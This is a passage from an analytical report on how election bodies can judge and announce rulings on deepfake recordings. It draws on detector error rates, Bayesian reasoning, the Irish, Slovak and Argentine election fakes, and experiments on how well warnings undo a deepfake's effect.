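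### Kinds of evidence

Examiners can analyze the recording itself, search for an original it was made from, trace the file's history, and investigate the event it appears to show. Each method fails in different circumstances.

#### Detection software

A detector is a program trained on large numbers of genuine and synthetic recordings to recognise statistical traces of synthesis. It works in minutes and needs only the recording. But it is trained on past fakes, and Hsu Chih-chung says in an interview published by the Taiwan FactCheck Center that generation has developed much faster than detection. A swapped face leaves traces around the join, which a fully synthetic picture lacks.

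Each time somebody forwards a video, an app may compress it again and destroy the fine detail that detectors depend on. Hsu recommends also looking for coarse errors that survive copying. For instance, a real speaker's lips visibly close on some sounds, while forged lips often blur or never quite meet. Audio clips lack such visual cues, which is one reason they are harder to judge than videos.

Error rates that developers measure on clean test files are a poor guide to how well a detector will judge a clip that has passed through three messaging apps. The Canadian detector's figures, 22% of fakes missed and 0.8% of genuine pictures wrongly flagged, are more useful because the test used pictures from the campaign itself. But they are for still images, and there is no good reason to assume they hold for compressed phone audio. A ruling body should ask its supplier for the same two error rates,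 measured on recordings like the ones it will receive and on fakes from recent generators, and repeat the test before each election.

#### Source footage

The original recording is often the strongest evidence of a fake because anyone can check it. In 2025 or later, a 69-second video spread in which You Si-kun, a former speaker of Taiwan's legislature, seemed to denounce the legislator Wang Yi-chuan. The Taiwan FactCheck Center noticed Radio Free Asia's logo and a caption placing the interview in Washington. These clues led it to an interview from May 16, 2023, in which You discussed his trip and the defence of Taiwan but did not mention Wang. The center also ran detection software, which gave a high probability of manipulation, though the original interview had made that result largely unnecessary.

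Original footage also showed that a clip of Lai from the 2024 campaign was fake. He seemed to praise his two rivals in the clip, but he criticised them in the original. Finding the original works for face swaps and altered speech because the forger started from real footage. It cannot work for a voice generated entirely by a program, as the invented phone call probably would be. Failing to find an original is therefore almost no evidence of whether a clip is real.

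#### Metadata and provenance records

A digital file usually carries metadata, such as the time of recording, the device and the software that last saved it. Platforms commonly remove it when someone posts the file, and a forger can edit it, so it is most useful when police seize the original phone. A provenance record is harder to forge. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed history to the file, and anyone can check whether the file has changed since. A valid record from a trusted camera is good evidence that a recording is genuine, but most genuine recordings have no such record, so a missing one doesn't show that a recording is fake. Hsu also favours watermarks, hidden marks that a generator puts in its own output, but a forger can choose a generator that adds none.

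Investigators also study the accounts that spread a clip. Fact Link found that one account behind the drug video had posted malicious deepfakes before and another was located in China. The BBC and The Reporter found that accounts claiming to be Taiwanese used simplified Chinese characters, which Taiwan does not use, and posted at times that matched office hours. Such evidence can indicate who is running a campaign and justifies suspicion, but it doesn't prove that a recording is fake, because accounts with terrible records can post real recordings and foreign intelligence services also leak genuine material.

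#### Witnesses and alibis

You's supposed outburst had another flaw that took no technical skill to find. It attacked Wang as a legislator, but Wang did not take his seat until December 2, 2024, more than 18 months after the interview. Investigators can test claims about time or place. The email with the Ko recording named the week and the kind of meeting, so police could have asked the people who attended. A careful forger will avoid such details, and the captions on the Shen audio called it only a private recording.

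A candidate's denial is weaker evidence than it sounds, because she would deny a real recording too. Evidence she does not control is far better, such as a phone company's logs, building entry data, or the account of the other person on the call.

### What a detector's flag means

Suppose that police run the invented phone call through a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips, and it flags the call as fake. These figures and the others in this calculation are illustrative. The probability that the call is fake also depends on what share of the clips that reach the police are fake, so it is not necessarily 90%.

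Take 1,000 clips, of which 5% are fake. The detector catches 45 of the 50 fakes and also flags 95 of the 950 genuine clips. Of the 140 flagged clips, 45 are fake, or 32%. The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which combines the strength of new evidence with what was likely beforehand. If *p* is the share of fakes among the submitted clips, *s* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine clips that it wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged clip is fake is

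*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

| Share of submitted clips that are fake | Chance that a flagged clip is fake | Chance that an unflagged clip is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% |
| 70% | 95% | 21% |

The first row resembles a monitoring system that scans everything people post, while the last resembles a police desk that receives only recordings that candidates have paid to dispute. The same software result is much more credible at the police desk if most candidates who complain are honest.

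At the Canadian detector's measured error rates, a flagged clip in the middle row would have a 98% chance of being fake, because the detector rarely flags genuine clips. But an unflagged clip in the last row would still have a 34% chance of being fake. Such a detector can support a finding of "fabricated" much better than a finding of "genuine".

Some programs report a score instead of a flag, and a middling score such as 60% is easy to misread. If the developers tuned the program on equal numbers of fake and genuine clips, and 60 of every 100 clips with that score were fake, the score is only one and a half times as likely to come from a fake as from a genuine clip. A clip with that score then has a 39% chance of being fake if 30% of submitted clips are fake, and a 78% chance if 70% are. A laboratory that publishes "60%" without saying what share of submitted clips are fake tells voters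 very little and lets each side interpret the score as it likes.

Examiners can combine several pieces of evidence in the same way. In the middle row, the phone call starts at 30%, and the detector's flag raises it to 79%. The clip might also mention when the call took place, and the phone company might have no record of a call at that hour. If such a gap is ten times as likely when the clip is fake as when it is genuine, the probability rises to about 97%. The candidate's denial adds much less. If 99% of innocent candidates and 90% of guilty ones would deny the call, the denial alone raises the estimate from 30% to 32%.

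A second detector also adds less evidence than it seems to. A second flag from a program with the same error rates would raise the probability that the recording is fake from 79% to 97%, but only if the two programs made their mistakes independently. Programs trained on similar recordings tend to fail on the same clips. A missing phone record is better supporting evidence because poor audio quality cannot cause it.

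### Why "undetermined" has to be available

Suppose a police force must rule each clip either "fabricated" or "genuine" and has only the illustrative detector to go on. It receives 100 clips, 30 of them fake. The detector flags 34, of which 27 are fake and seven are genuine. If the police call every flagged clip fabricated, about one in five of those rulings will be wrong, and each wrong ruling will help a politician deny something she really said. If they call the flagged clips genuine instead, they endorse 27 forgeries. The evidence is too weak to support either answer, however carefully the police word it.

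If examiners can also answer "undetermined", they might announce "fabricated" only when the probability that a recording is fake is above 95%, and "genuine" only when it is below 5%. On the detector's result alone, all 34 flagged clips would be undetermined until the examiners found better evidence, such as the source footage. The right thresholds are a matter of judgment, and an election body might reasonably require more than 95% before publicly calling a recording fake.

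A ruling that a recording is genuine should require stronger evidence than a ruling that it is fake. One impossible date can prove that a recording is fake, but a recording can pass every test and still come from a generator whose output the tests do not detect. Proving that a recording is real usually requires the original file, the recording device, a trustworthy provenance record or a second recording of the same event. Without one of these, examiners can say only that they found no sign of manipulation. Many listeners will take that to mean the recording is genuine, so the official wording should make clear that it does not.

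Under Taiwan's law, a platform must remove a recording only if the police find that it is a deepfake, so a finding of "undetermined" has the same effect on the platform as "genuine". That is defensible for removal, since the state should not take down a recording that may be real. But it informs voters poorly, because they also need to know that nobody has authenticated the recording. The standard for informing voters can differ from the standard for removal, and a body that publishes its findings can report doubt without ordering anything.

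A politician trying to explain away a real recording may quote an undetermined finding as a partial acquittal. Officials can reduce this risk by reporting each result separately instead of giving a one-word verdict. In the Cheng case, if the magazine's analysis was right, they could have said that the footage had cuts, that they could not tell whether AI was used, and that the man's identity remained unproven. For the phone call, 48 hours before the vote, a first notice might report that software found signs of synthesis, that this is not enough to call the clip fabricated, and that the police are waiting for phone records. If the records show no call, the police can replace the notice with a ruling.

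## Ruling before most voters have seen the fake

If the police wait for the phone company's answer before ruling on the invented phone call, the clip keeps spreading. The harm from waiting depends on how quickly people hear the clip and how quickly officials and platforms can act. A fake news bulletin in Ireland in October 2025 provides some actual timings, although accounts of it conflict.

### The Irish withdrawal video

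On Tuesday, October 21, 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted an imitation of a bulletin by RTÉ, the national broadcaster. A synthetic newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, the independent candidate who led the polls, had left the race, and a synthetic Connolly confirmed it. A synthetic political correspondent then said that Friday's election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would automatically become president. A disinformation researcher explained in RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake* that the forgers had mixed real and AI-generated footage and copied RTÉ's set and graphics correctly.

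The video was already circulating while Connolly took part in the final television debate that evening. Art O'Leary, chief executive of Ireland's Electoral Commission, said his team spotted it at 10.30 p.m. and reported it to Meta, Facebook's owner, before midnight, according to the Irish Examiner's *Stopping deepfake videos from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'*. The team used a channel that gives priority to reports from selected organisations. O'Leary got up at four in the morning and found the account suspended, he told the Irish Examiner in *Disinformation, the electoral register, abuse of politicians*.

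The Irish Times, by contrast, reported that the video was live for almost 12 hours and that Meta removed the account on Wednesday after a newspaper, the Irish Independent, contacted the company. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* attributed the removal to the Commission's complaint. According to RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*, Meta removed the page on Tuesday, but a YouTube channel carrying the same fakes was still up on Wednesday morning. YouTube later closed the channel. X left copies online and said it would label them "manipulated media".

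Connolly denied on Wednesday that she had dropped out of the race. "I am absolutely still a candidate for President of Ireland," she said, according to The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race*. Her campaign also filed a formal complaint with the Commission.

### Minutes or 12 hours

In November O'Leary told a parliamentary committee that his team had caught the video within minutes of its appearing online. The Irish Times reported that it was on Facebook for 12 hours before it was removed. Both accounts can be right only if Meta took until Wednesday morning to remove it.

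O'Leary's recollection that the account was gone by 4 a.m. on Wednesday does not fit with that. If the account posted the video shortly before 10.30 p.m. on Tuesday and the video stayed up for 12 hours, it came down at about 10 a.m., six hours after he saw that the account was gone. If the video had already been up for 12 hours when the account disappeared, it went up by about 4 p.m. on Tuesday, and the Commission took more than six hours to notice it. Meta's log of posting and removal times would settle the question. Until it is published, the 12 hours are best read as an upper limit, and "within minutes" as a description of the Commission's monitoring, which worked if the video went up that evening.

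Neither figure measures how long voters waited for somebody in authority to tell them the bulletin was false, which is the time that matters most for a ruling. Anybody who saw it on Tuesday evening had to wait until Wednesday for Connolly's denial. The Commission promptly asked the platforms to take the bulletin down, and its published statement described that request and urged people to ask who was telling them something and why. In the passages quoted in the press, the Commission did not say that Connolly was still standing or that voting would go ahead on Friday, so the statement was hardly a ruling.

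O'Leary told the committee that his organisation had no regulatory authority in the matter. The Electoral Reform Act 2022 contains powers to compel platforms to remove election disinformation, but the government has not brought them into force because the European Commission raised concerns. They were still not in force according to the Irish Electoral Commission's *Annual Report* (2026). However, an official can publish a statement on a website without having power over Facebook. The same act makes the Electoral Commission responsible for informing the public about electoral processes, which surely covers whether an election is taking place.

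The Commission would have needed to word its ruling carefully. A third candidate, Jim Gavin, really had abandoned his campaign earlier that month, and his name stayed on the ballot. He received 103,568 first-preference votes, according to International IDEA's *Presidential Election, 24 October 2025*. His withdrawal made the fake more plausible, and pointing out that Connolly's name was on the ballot would not have refuted it. But Gavin's case also showed that a late withdrawal doesn't cancel an Irish election. After one call to Connolly's campaign, the Commission could have announced that she was still a candidate and that polling stations would open on Friday as planned.

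### Who saw it, and whether it mattered

The Irish Times reported that the withdrawal video had almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares before Facebook removed it. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported more than 160,000 views for the same video. That number is more plausible as a total for the account's series of fake bulletins, which included one announcing that 56% of ballots were spoiled, and it may overstate the withdrawal video's Facebook audience more than fivefold. The Irish Examiner also reported tens of thousands of views on X, where the video stayed up, so 30,000 is too low for all platforms together.

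The Facebook page described itself as "NOT The Real RTE News!", as The Journal's *Convincing AI-generated videos and images are flooding social media* pointed out, and many commenters recognised the fake. But a page's disclaimer doesn't accompany a video when people share it. Barry Scannell, a lawyer on the government's AI advisory council, told RTÉ that he checked other news sites for the story before he looked at the page it came from.

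Connolly won with 63% of first preferences to Humphreys' 29%. The 213,738 spoiled ballots made up 12.9% of the total, which implies about 1.44 million valid votes and a lead of roughly 490,000. Even if each of the 160,000 views had come from a different Connolly supporter who then switched to Humphreys, her lead would have shrunk by 320,000 and she would still have won comfortably. Her victory is therefore no evidence that the official response worked. In a contest decided by a few thousand votes, the same overnight delay could have mattered a great deal.

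### How quickly platforms and users respond

The Irish election also produced some of the best recent figures on platforms' response times. EDMO Ireland, the Irish hub of an EU-funded network that studies disinformation, flagged 177 posts and accounts over five weeks through a reporting scheme that several platforms had joined voluntarily. TikTok took an average of 6 hours to respond, Meta 8 and LinkedIn about 20 (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026, *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*). Platforms acted on only about half of the flagged items, and many items stayed up for days. X does not take part in the scheme.

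On average, then, Meta would have answered a midnight report at about eight in the morning. A removal on Wednesday morning is plausible, although Meta may have given the Commission's reports higher priority than the researchers'.

Platforms seem to have given more weight to which rule a post broke than to how misleading it was. They removed or blocked all 49 illegal items, mostly photographs of marked ballots, but acted on only 13 of the 85 items that O'Brien and Culloty classed as election disinformation. Of 26 AI-generated items, YouTube acted on eight out of nine and TikTok on five out of ten, while Meta acted on none of the five it received. Yet Meta and YouTube both removed RTÉ News AI, citing their rules against impersonation. An official reporting a fake bulletin would do well to cite the impersonation rule before explaining the danger to voters.

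Labels are no more reliable. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, and its Irish partner found 43 election posts containing AI-generated media, of which only 14% carried a label (*Irish Presidential Election 2025*, 2025). The Connolly video had a label on YouTube but none on Facebook, where far more people saw it.

Corrections written by users take longer still. Any participant in X's Community Notes programme can propose a note correcting a post, but X displays the note only after raters with differing views have found it helpful. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of about 30,000 notes on health posts, the median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and voting added another 7.2 hours. Almost 88% of the notes never collected enough votes for a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026), also about health posts, reports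 that raters ultimately judge 10.1% of notes helpful.

Community Notes about a candidate might be slower than notes about vaccines, because raters who disagree about politics have to agree about the note. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) raises the general problem that collecting enough diverse ratings can take so long that most of the spread has already happened. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that users often point out an error in the comments before a note appears. Political posts drew other comments sooner, but not fact-checking comments significantly sooner.

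### What a late correction can still change

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) measured how a correction affected a post's later spread. The researchers followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which users had proposed notes. X eventually displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a baseline from posts that had spread in the same way until the note appeared but never got one themselves, then compared the two over the next 48 hours.

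After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer new reposts and 13.5% fewer new views than its comparison. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%.

The two pairs of figures differ because the notes appeared late. A correction's effect on total spread is its effect on later spread multiplied by the share of spread still to come. Dividing 5.5 by 13.5 shows that 41% of views were still to come when the note appeared, so about 59% had already happened. The same division for reposts gives 25%, so three quarters of the reposting was over. Had the notes appeared at the moment of posting and worked equally well, they would have cut total reposts by nearly half instead of a ninth.

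These estimates are probably optimistic for an official ruling. A note sits directly under the post, where every later viewer can see it, whereas a ruling on an election commission's website reaches only the people who go there or hear about it on the news. More encouragingly for deepfakes, notes were associated with larger reductions on posts containing pictures or video, and on posts that the note's author said used altered media.

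### Timing a ruling on the invented clip

Suppose that the invented phone call will eventually collect 100,000 views if nobody intervenes, and that half of the remaining views arrive every three hours. If *h* is this half-life, the number of views still to come after *t* hours is

100,000 × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

If a fake gets 100,000 views in total and half of its remaining views come every three hours, a ruling after three hours comes before 50,000 of those views, and a ruling after 12 hours comes before about 6,000. If half of the remaining views come every six hours instead, the figures are about 71,000 and 25,000.

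Both half-lives are illustrative. The X data suggest that very popular posts may fade more slowly. If notes in the study by Slaughter and colleagues took about 17 or 18 hours to appear, as the health notes did, and 59% of views came before the notes, the half-life would be about 14 hours. That estimate mixes two samples, and the posts in it averaged almost three million views, so it is only a rough upper guess for a clip of this size.

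| Hours before the ruling | Views still to come, 3-hour half-life | 6-hour half-life | 14-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50,000 | 71,000 | 86,000 |
| 6 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 74,000 |
| 12 | 6,000 | 25,000 | 55,000 |
| 24 | 400 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 48 | almost none | 400 | 9,000 |

Britain aims to alert a candidate within three hours, and India's removal rule sets the same limit. That looks sensible in any of the columns. Taiwan's law gives platforms two days to act on a candidate's request, which is far too long to limit a clip's spread unless the clip fades very slowly.

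Delay matters most in the first few hours. With either of the shorter half-lives, delaying the ruling from the third hour to the twelfth allows about 45,000 more views, while waiting another 12 hours adds only 6,000 or 19,000, depending on the half-life. An official who has missed the first few hours therefore gains little by rushing and can more reasonably take the time to find the source footage or obtain the phone records. In the first three hours, when that evidence is seldom available, a provisional notice may be the most an official can honestly publish.

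Early rulings do little to stop people from watching. If a ruling cut later views by 13.5%, as X's notes did, it would prevent about 6,750 of the 100,000 views with a three-hour half-life when issued after three hours, and about 840 when issued after 12. The larger benefit is that people who hear the clip later can hear the correction with it. A takedown prevents more views, but only on the platform that carries it out.

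Viewing rates also change through the night, which the formula doesn't account for. If the Connolly video went up at around 10.30 p.m., most of Ireland was soon asleep, so removing it at 4 a.m. instead of 10 a.m. would have kept it from the morning audience. Those six hours probably mattered more than six hours of the previous night. A clip can also start spreading again when a well-known account reposts it.

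People who have already heard the clip need the ruling too, and for them the deadline is the moment they vote. A ruling 12 hours after the invented clip appears still leaves newspapers and broadcasters a day and a half to report it before the polls open. If a clip were posted on the eve of the vote, a ruling 12 hours later would leave them little or no time.

### The last two days and the silence period

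O'Leary told the Irish Examiner that fakes tend to appear in the last few days before polling because little time is left to debunk them. An election silence period, meant to give voters a pause from campaigning, can make this worse. Candidates and broadcasters have to respect it because the authorities know who they are, but anonymous accounts can ignore it. A fake can therefore circulate while the people best placed to answer it are worried about breaking the law.

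Slovakia's pre-election silence lasts 48 hours. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, a fake recording appeared on Facebook in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. In another clip, he seemed to talk about raising the price of beer. Šimečka and the journalist denied the conversation at once, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI use. These main corrections had no official standing, and the silence rules made it harder for his party and the broadcasters to publicise them.

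Progressive Slovakia finished second with about 18% of the vote, against 23% for Smer, the party of the former prime minister Robert Fico. RTÉ mentions the concern that the clips cost Šimečka votes. That suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the clips changed the result. Smer had led most opinion polls that year, so its victory can be explained without them, though they could still have moved some voters.

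On the night before the Buenos Aires city legislative election of May 18, 2025, accounts on X spread a fake video of Mauricio Macri, a former president of Argentina and leader of the PRO party. In it he appeared to announce that PRO's leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had withdrawn, and to ask her supporters to vote for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. PRO complained to the city's electoral tribunal, which ordered X to remove the posts while the pre-election silence period was still in force.

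Adorni won with about 30%, and Lospennato came third with about 16%. Their parties were competing for many of the same voters, and some would have moved to Adorni without the video, so the result doesn't show how many people the fake persuaded. The tribunal's order shows that silence rules don't have to stop the body that supervises the election from acting. But an order to a platform does little for a voter who saw the video at midnight and went to vote in the morning. That voter needed a public statement that Lospennato was still a candidate, which the tribunal could have based on its own records.

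A legislature can remove the remaining doubt by stating that an authenticity ruling is not campaigning and that the media may report one at any time. If the law doesn't address this, the election body can publish guidance before the campaign so that editors don't need to consult a lawyer before reporting a ruling.

### What to prepare before the campaign

The Irish Commission acted quickly mostly because it had agreed a channel with Meta in advance. O'Leary warned that other companies are less willing to cooperate, so an election body should test its contact at every platform before the campaign and find out who answers at night. It also needs mobile numbers for each candidate and campaign manager, since one call can establish whether a candidate has withdrawn. It should have contacts at broadcasters too, because forgers often imitate them to seem credible. RTÉ could have confirmed within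 minutes that it had never aired the bulletin.

Lawyers can approve much of the wording beforehand. False claims about procedure are predictable enough that officials can draft complete announcements with gaps for names and dates:

- "[Name] is still a candidate. Voting will take place on [date] as planned."
- "Polling stations have not moved. You can check yours at [address]."
- "We know about a recording of [name]. We have not established whether it is genuine, and we will report again by [time]."

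The third text commits officials to another announcement even if they have learned nothing more, so they have reason to choose the hour carefully. They should also have a request ready asking the platform to preserve the original file, the account's details and its logs, because this evidence may be hard to recover once the company has deleted the account. Connolly's campaign asked for such material the day after the video appeared.

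Staffing a post around the clock is less expensive than it sounds if officials do it only during the campaign. It takes five people, an eighth of the 40 employees the Irish Commission had at the end of 2025. The Commission spent about €3.1 million on pay that year, or roughly €90,000 per employee, so five people for one month would cost less than €40,000. Its provisional accounts show more than €4 million of unspent budget.

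The person on duty must also have the authority to publish, or be able to reach someone who has it. If a ruling needs signatures from a chairman, a lawyer and a press officer who are all asleep, it will be delayed even with continuous monitoring. An election body can check for such delays by sending its duty officer a test video at 10:30 on a Tuesday night and timing how long the draft announcement takes to reach the website.

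## How far a ruling undoes the damage of a fake

A ruling can reach voters in time and still fail to win back the votes a candidate lost because of the fake. A voter who learns that a recorded phone call is fake has to reconsider both whether the candidate said those words and what sort of person she is. Researchers who measure both opinions often find that a correction persuades people the recording is fake without fully restoring their view of the person in it. An election body that surveys voters and finds that nine in ten know the clip was fake might therefore wrongly conclude that the candidate has recovered.

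### The continued influence effect

Long before deepfakes, psychologists studied how false information keeps influencing people after it is corrected, which they call the continued influence effect. Their experiments often use a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read a series of reports, one of which blames the fire on carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later report withdraws that explanation. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes how many participants still mention the liquids when asked what could have caused the explosions, although they remember the details of the story. The correction reduces reliance on the false information, but participants often still rely on it more than people who never read it.

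One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event and dislike gaps in it. A report that only rules out flammable liquids as the cause of a fire leaves readers without a cause, and many prefer a complete but false story to an incomplete one. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, cite experiments that support this account. When participants learn that arson caused the fire, the new explanation can eliminate the influence of the false one.

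The effect is less consistent for opinions about a person. In three experiments by Mickelberg and colleagues, participants read 27 statements about a man called John. Most were neutral, but one accused him of bad behaviour and a later one withdrew the accusation. When the accusation was an affair with his best friend's wife, or concerned a neighbour's chestnut tree that blocked his view, John's likability returned to about the level in a group that had never read it. When he was accused of kicking his dog hard in the head, which had lowered his likability the most to begin with, some of the damage remained. The pooled results of the three experiments were inconclusive.

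The researchers suggest that retractions work better for claims about people because a person's behaviour can have many explanations, so withdrawing one claim leaves no obvious gap. Politicians may be an exception, since voters already have ideas about them that a false story can fit. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative political information kept shaping attitudes even when it was corrected immediately. Mickelberg and colleagues describe work that used a false story about a fictional candidate taking donations from a convicted felon. The story still hurt the candidate after it was corrected, but only among participants from the opposing party. Those people were unlikely to vote for the candidate anyway, so a corrected story may do less lasting damage to votes than to goodwill.

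### The bribery video

The closest test of a ruling on a deepfake is Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They showed people deepfakes with and without a warning, and made the videos themselves so that no participant could have seen them before.

For the first two experiments, the researchers filmed a 60-second scene in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seems to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. They then made a deepfake with the same script by swapping another actor's face onto the original actor. A control version of the real video had slot-machine noise over the incriminating words, so viewers learned nothing about his guilt.

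After watching, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake. Both scales ran from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". A viewer who completely disregards a fake should answer about the same as someone who saw the control version.

Experiment 1 had 175 American participants. Those who saw the deepfake after a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. They also thought him less suitable for public office, the closest measure to a vote in these experiments. But nobody in Experiment 1 saw the fake without a warning, so we can't tell from it how much harm the warning prevented.

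Experiment 2 divided 275 Americans into seven groups and added a general warning, which only asked viewers to be aware that deepfake videos exist.

| Video and warning | Guilt | Belief that the video is fake | Share who judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86.5% |
| Fake, general warning | 0.73 | 0.18 | 62.5% |
| Fake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47.1% |
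| Real, no warning | 2.18 | 0.33 | 89.7% |
| Real, general warning | 1.49 | −0.18 | 82.1% |
| Real, specific warning | 1.29 | 0.97 | 65.8% |
| Control | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10.4% |

The unwarned fake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control group, and the specific warning lowered it by 1.52 points, removing about 63% of the rise. The warning removed less of the increase, about 52%, when measured by the share of people who judged Carter guilty based on the video. That share was 10.4% in the control group, 86.5% among people who saw the fake without a warning, and 47.1% among those who received the specific warning.

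Some people kept blaming Carter because they did not believe the warning, but others believed it and still blamed him. In Experiment 1, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning thought the video was fake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for all 75, and 28 of the 52 cited what he said in the video as a reason for finding him guilty. In Experiment 2, 47 people saw the fake after either kind of warning and concluded that it was fake. Their average was 0.43, so about 30% of the rise in guilt ratings remained.

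Some of that 30% is rational, because people who thought the video was "maybe" a deepfake also counted as believing it was one. Suppose a viewer would put the chance that Carter takes bribes at 10% without the video and is certain of it if the video is real. If she is 70% sure that the video is fake, she should put his guilt at 37% (the 30% chance that the video is real, plus a tenth of 70%). If she is 95% sure, the figure falls to 14.5%. A ruling backed by better evidence can therefore reduce the damage by removing doubt. The continued influence effect is the damage that remains once there is no doubt, and Clark and Lewandowsky's averages combine it with the damage caused by doubt.

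### The vegan influencer

Experiment 3 tested whether the result depended on politics, crime or the face-swapping software. Its 223 British participants watched a two-minute video in which Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confesses to eating meat. The researchers used AI to generate the fake from a three-minute recording of the actor telling an unrelated story, and filmed a real version from the same script.

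Among people who saw the fake, 87.5% of those given no warning believed, because of the video, that Palmer had been seen eating a burger, compared with 56% of those given a specific warning. The warned group's average rating was 1.04, compared with 2.00 for people who saw the real confession without a warning. Thirty of the 50 people who saw the fake with a warning accepted that it was fake, but half of those 30 still relied on what she said. The experiment had no control group that heard no confession, so no equivalent of the 63% can be calculated.

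Clark and Lewandowsky point out a weakness in all three experiments, which is that participants were judging a fictional character in a fictional deepfake. Some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story and judged the character guilty within it, even after being warned that the video was fake. The researchers found no sign of this confusion in participants' written explanations, but they could not rule it out. If it did happen, the experiments overstate how much of the harm to a real candidate would remain after a warning.

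### General and specific warnings

In Experiment 2, the general warning lowered the guilt rating almost as much as the specific one, to 0.73 compared with 0.62 for the specific warning. The two groups had only 40 and 34 people, so a moderate difference between the warnings could have gone unnoticed. The general warning did not make viewers more likely to think the video was fake. They seem to have given less weight to video evidence as a whole, without deciding whether this video was fake.

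General warnings also lowered the guilt rating for the real video confession from 2.18 to 1.49, a drop equal to more than a quarter of the rating's rise over the control group. An election commission that runs advertisements about deepfakes, as Taiwan's did in 2026, may therefore also be protecting politicians who really have taken bribes. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, also found that general warnings made people doubt real videos. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such warnings.

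General warnings don't help people find the fake either. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed British participants five videos of the actor Tom Cruise and told one group that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of that group selected only the deepfake, barely more than the 20% expected if everyone had chosen one video at random. The rest selected at least one genuine video.

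A specific warning limits the doubt to one recording, which helps only if the warning is correct. When Clark and Lewandowsky wrongly told people that the real bribery video was a deepfake, the guilt rating fell to 1.29, and viewers leaned towards thinking the video was fake. The same false warning on the real influencer video hardly changed viewers' minds about whether it was real, and her guilt rating was 1.56 instead of 2.00, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrongly ruling a real video fake can clear a guilty politician in some voters' minds, but it doesn't always.

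Without a warning, viewers rated the fake and real versions of the bribery video about equally likely to be deepfakes. Viewers given a specific warning rated the fake 1.88 and the real one 0.97. They apparently looked for flaws and found more of them in the fake. Of the 28 people who identified the fake after the specific warning, 20 mentioned something about the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only 12 mentioned the warning. Better forgeries will have fewer defects for viewers to find, so a ruling's effect will depend more on how much people trust whoever issues it.

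How much a warning reduces belief also depends on its wording. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images that had circulated. In the first experiment, labeling an image only as AI-generated reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while labeling it as manipulated reduced belief by 0.27. In the second, a label stating both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34.

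A ruling should therefore do more than report that the police found signs of AI. Voters care about whether the person really said it, so the ruling can open with "She did not say this" and then give the technical finding as evidence, if that finding is strong enough to support the statement.

### A fake witness

A deepfake can damage a candidate without imitating them. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), Spearing, Norgard and colleagues gave 1,250 British participants a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run crash. The control group, about a fifth of the participants, read only the briefing. The rest also watched a deepfake of a podcast interview in which a woman says she recognised the driver as Christian Whittaker, a local politician. Half of these viewers were first warned that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was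 therefore likely to be false.

The warning made viewers rate the video as less reliable and Whittaker as less guilty. Even so, warned viewers thought him guiltier than people who had never seen the video did. This experiment had about 250 people in each group, so its evidence is much firmer than that from the bribery experiments, in which most groups had fewer than 50.

The researchers suggest that a gap in viewers' mental model explains the result. Somebody was driving when the crash happened, and the fake witness named the driver. The warning cast doubt on that name without offering another. The wording "likely to be false" may also have let some viewers suspect Whittaker without ignoring the warning.

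Spearing and colleagues also tried to strengthen the warning by making the witness less believable. In the first experiment, some participants heard her speak with an Indian accent instead of a British one, because earlier research had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. But viewers rated the Indian-accented version as more reliable and Whittaker as guiltier. The researchers suspect British listeners notice the flaws of synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent.

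In the second experiment, with another 1,250 people, a voice-over introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction reduced Whittaker's perceived guilt, but the warning helped less when viewers already distrusted the witness. Together, the warning and the unflattering introduction cut the video's effect on perceived guilt by only about half, compared with the doctor introduction and no warning.

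An official gains little by attacking the character of the person in a fake, and doing so may be unjust, since the face could belong to a real woman who never gave the interview. Taiwan's examination procedure would not help Whittaker either, because it covers only recordings of the candidate who applies.

### Pelosi and Buma

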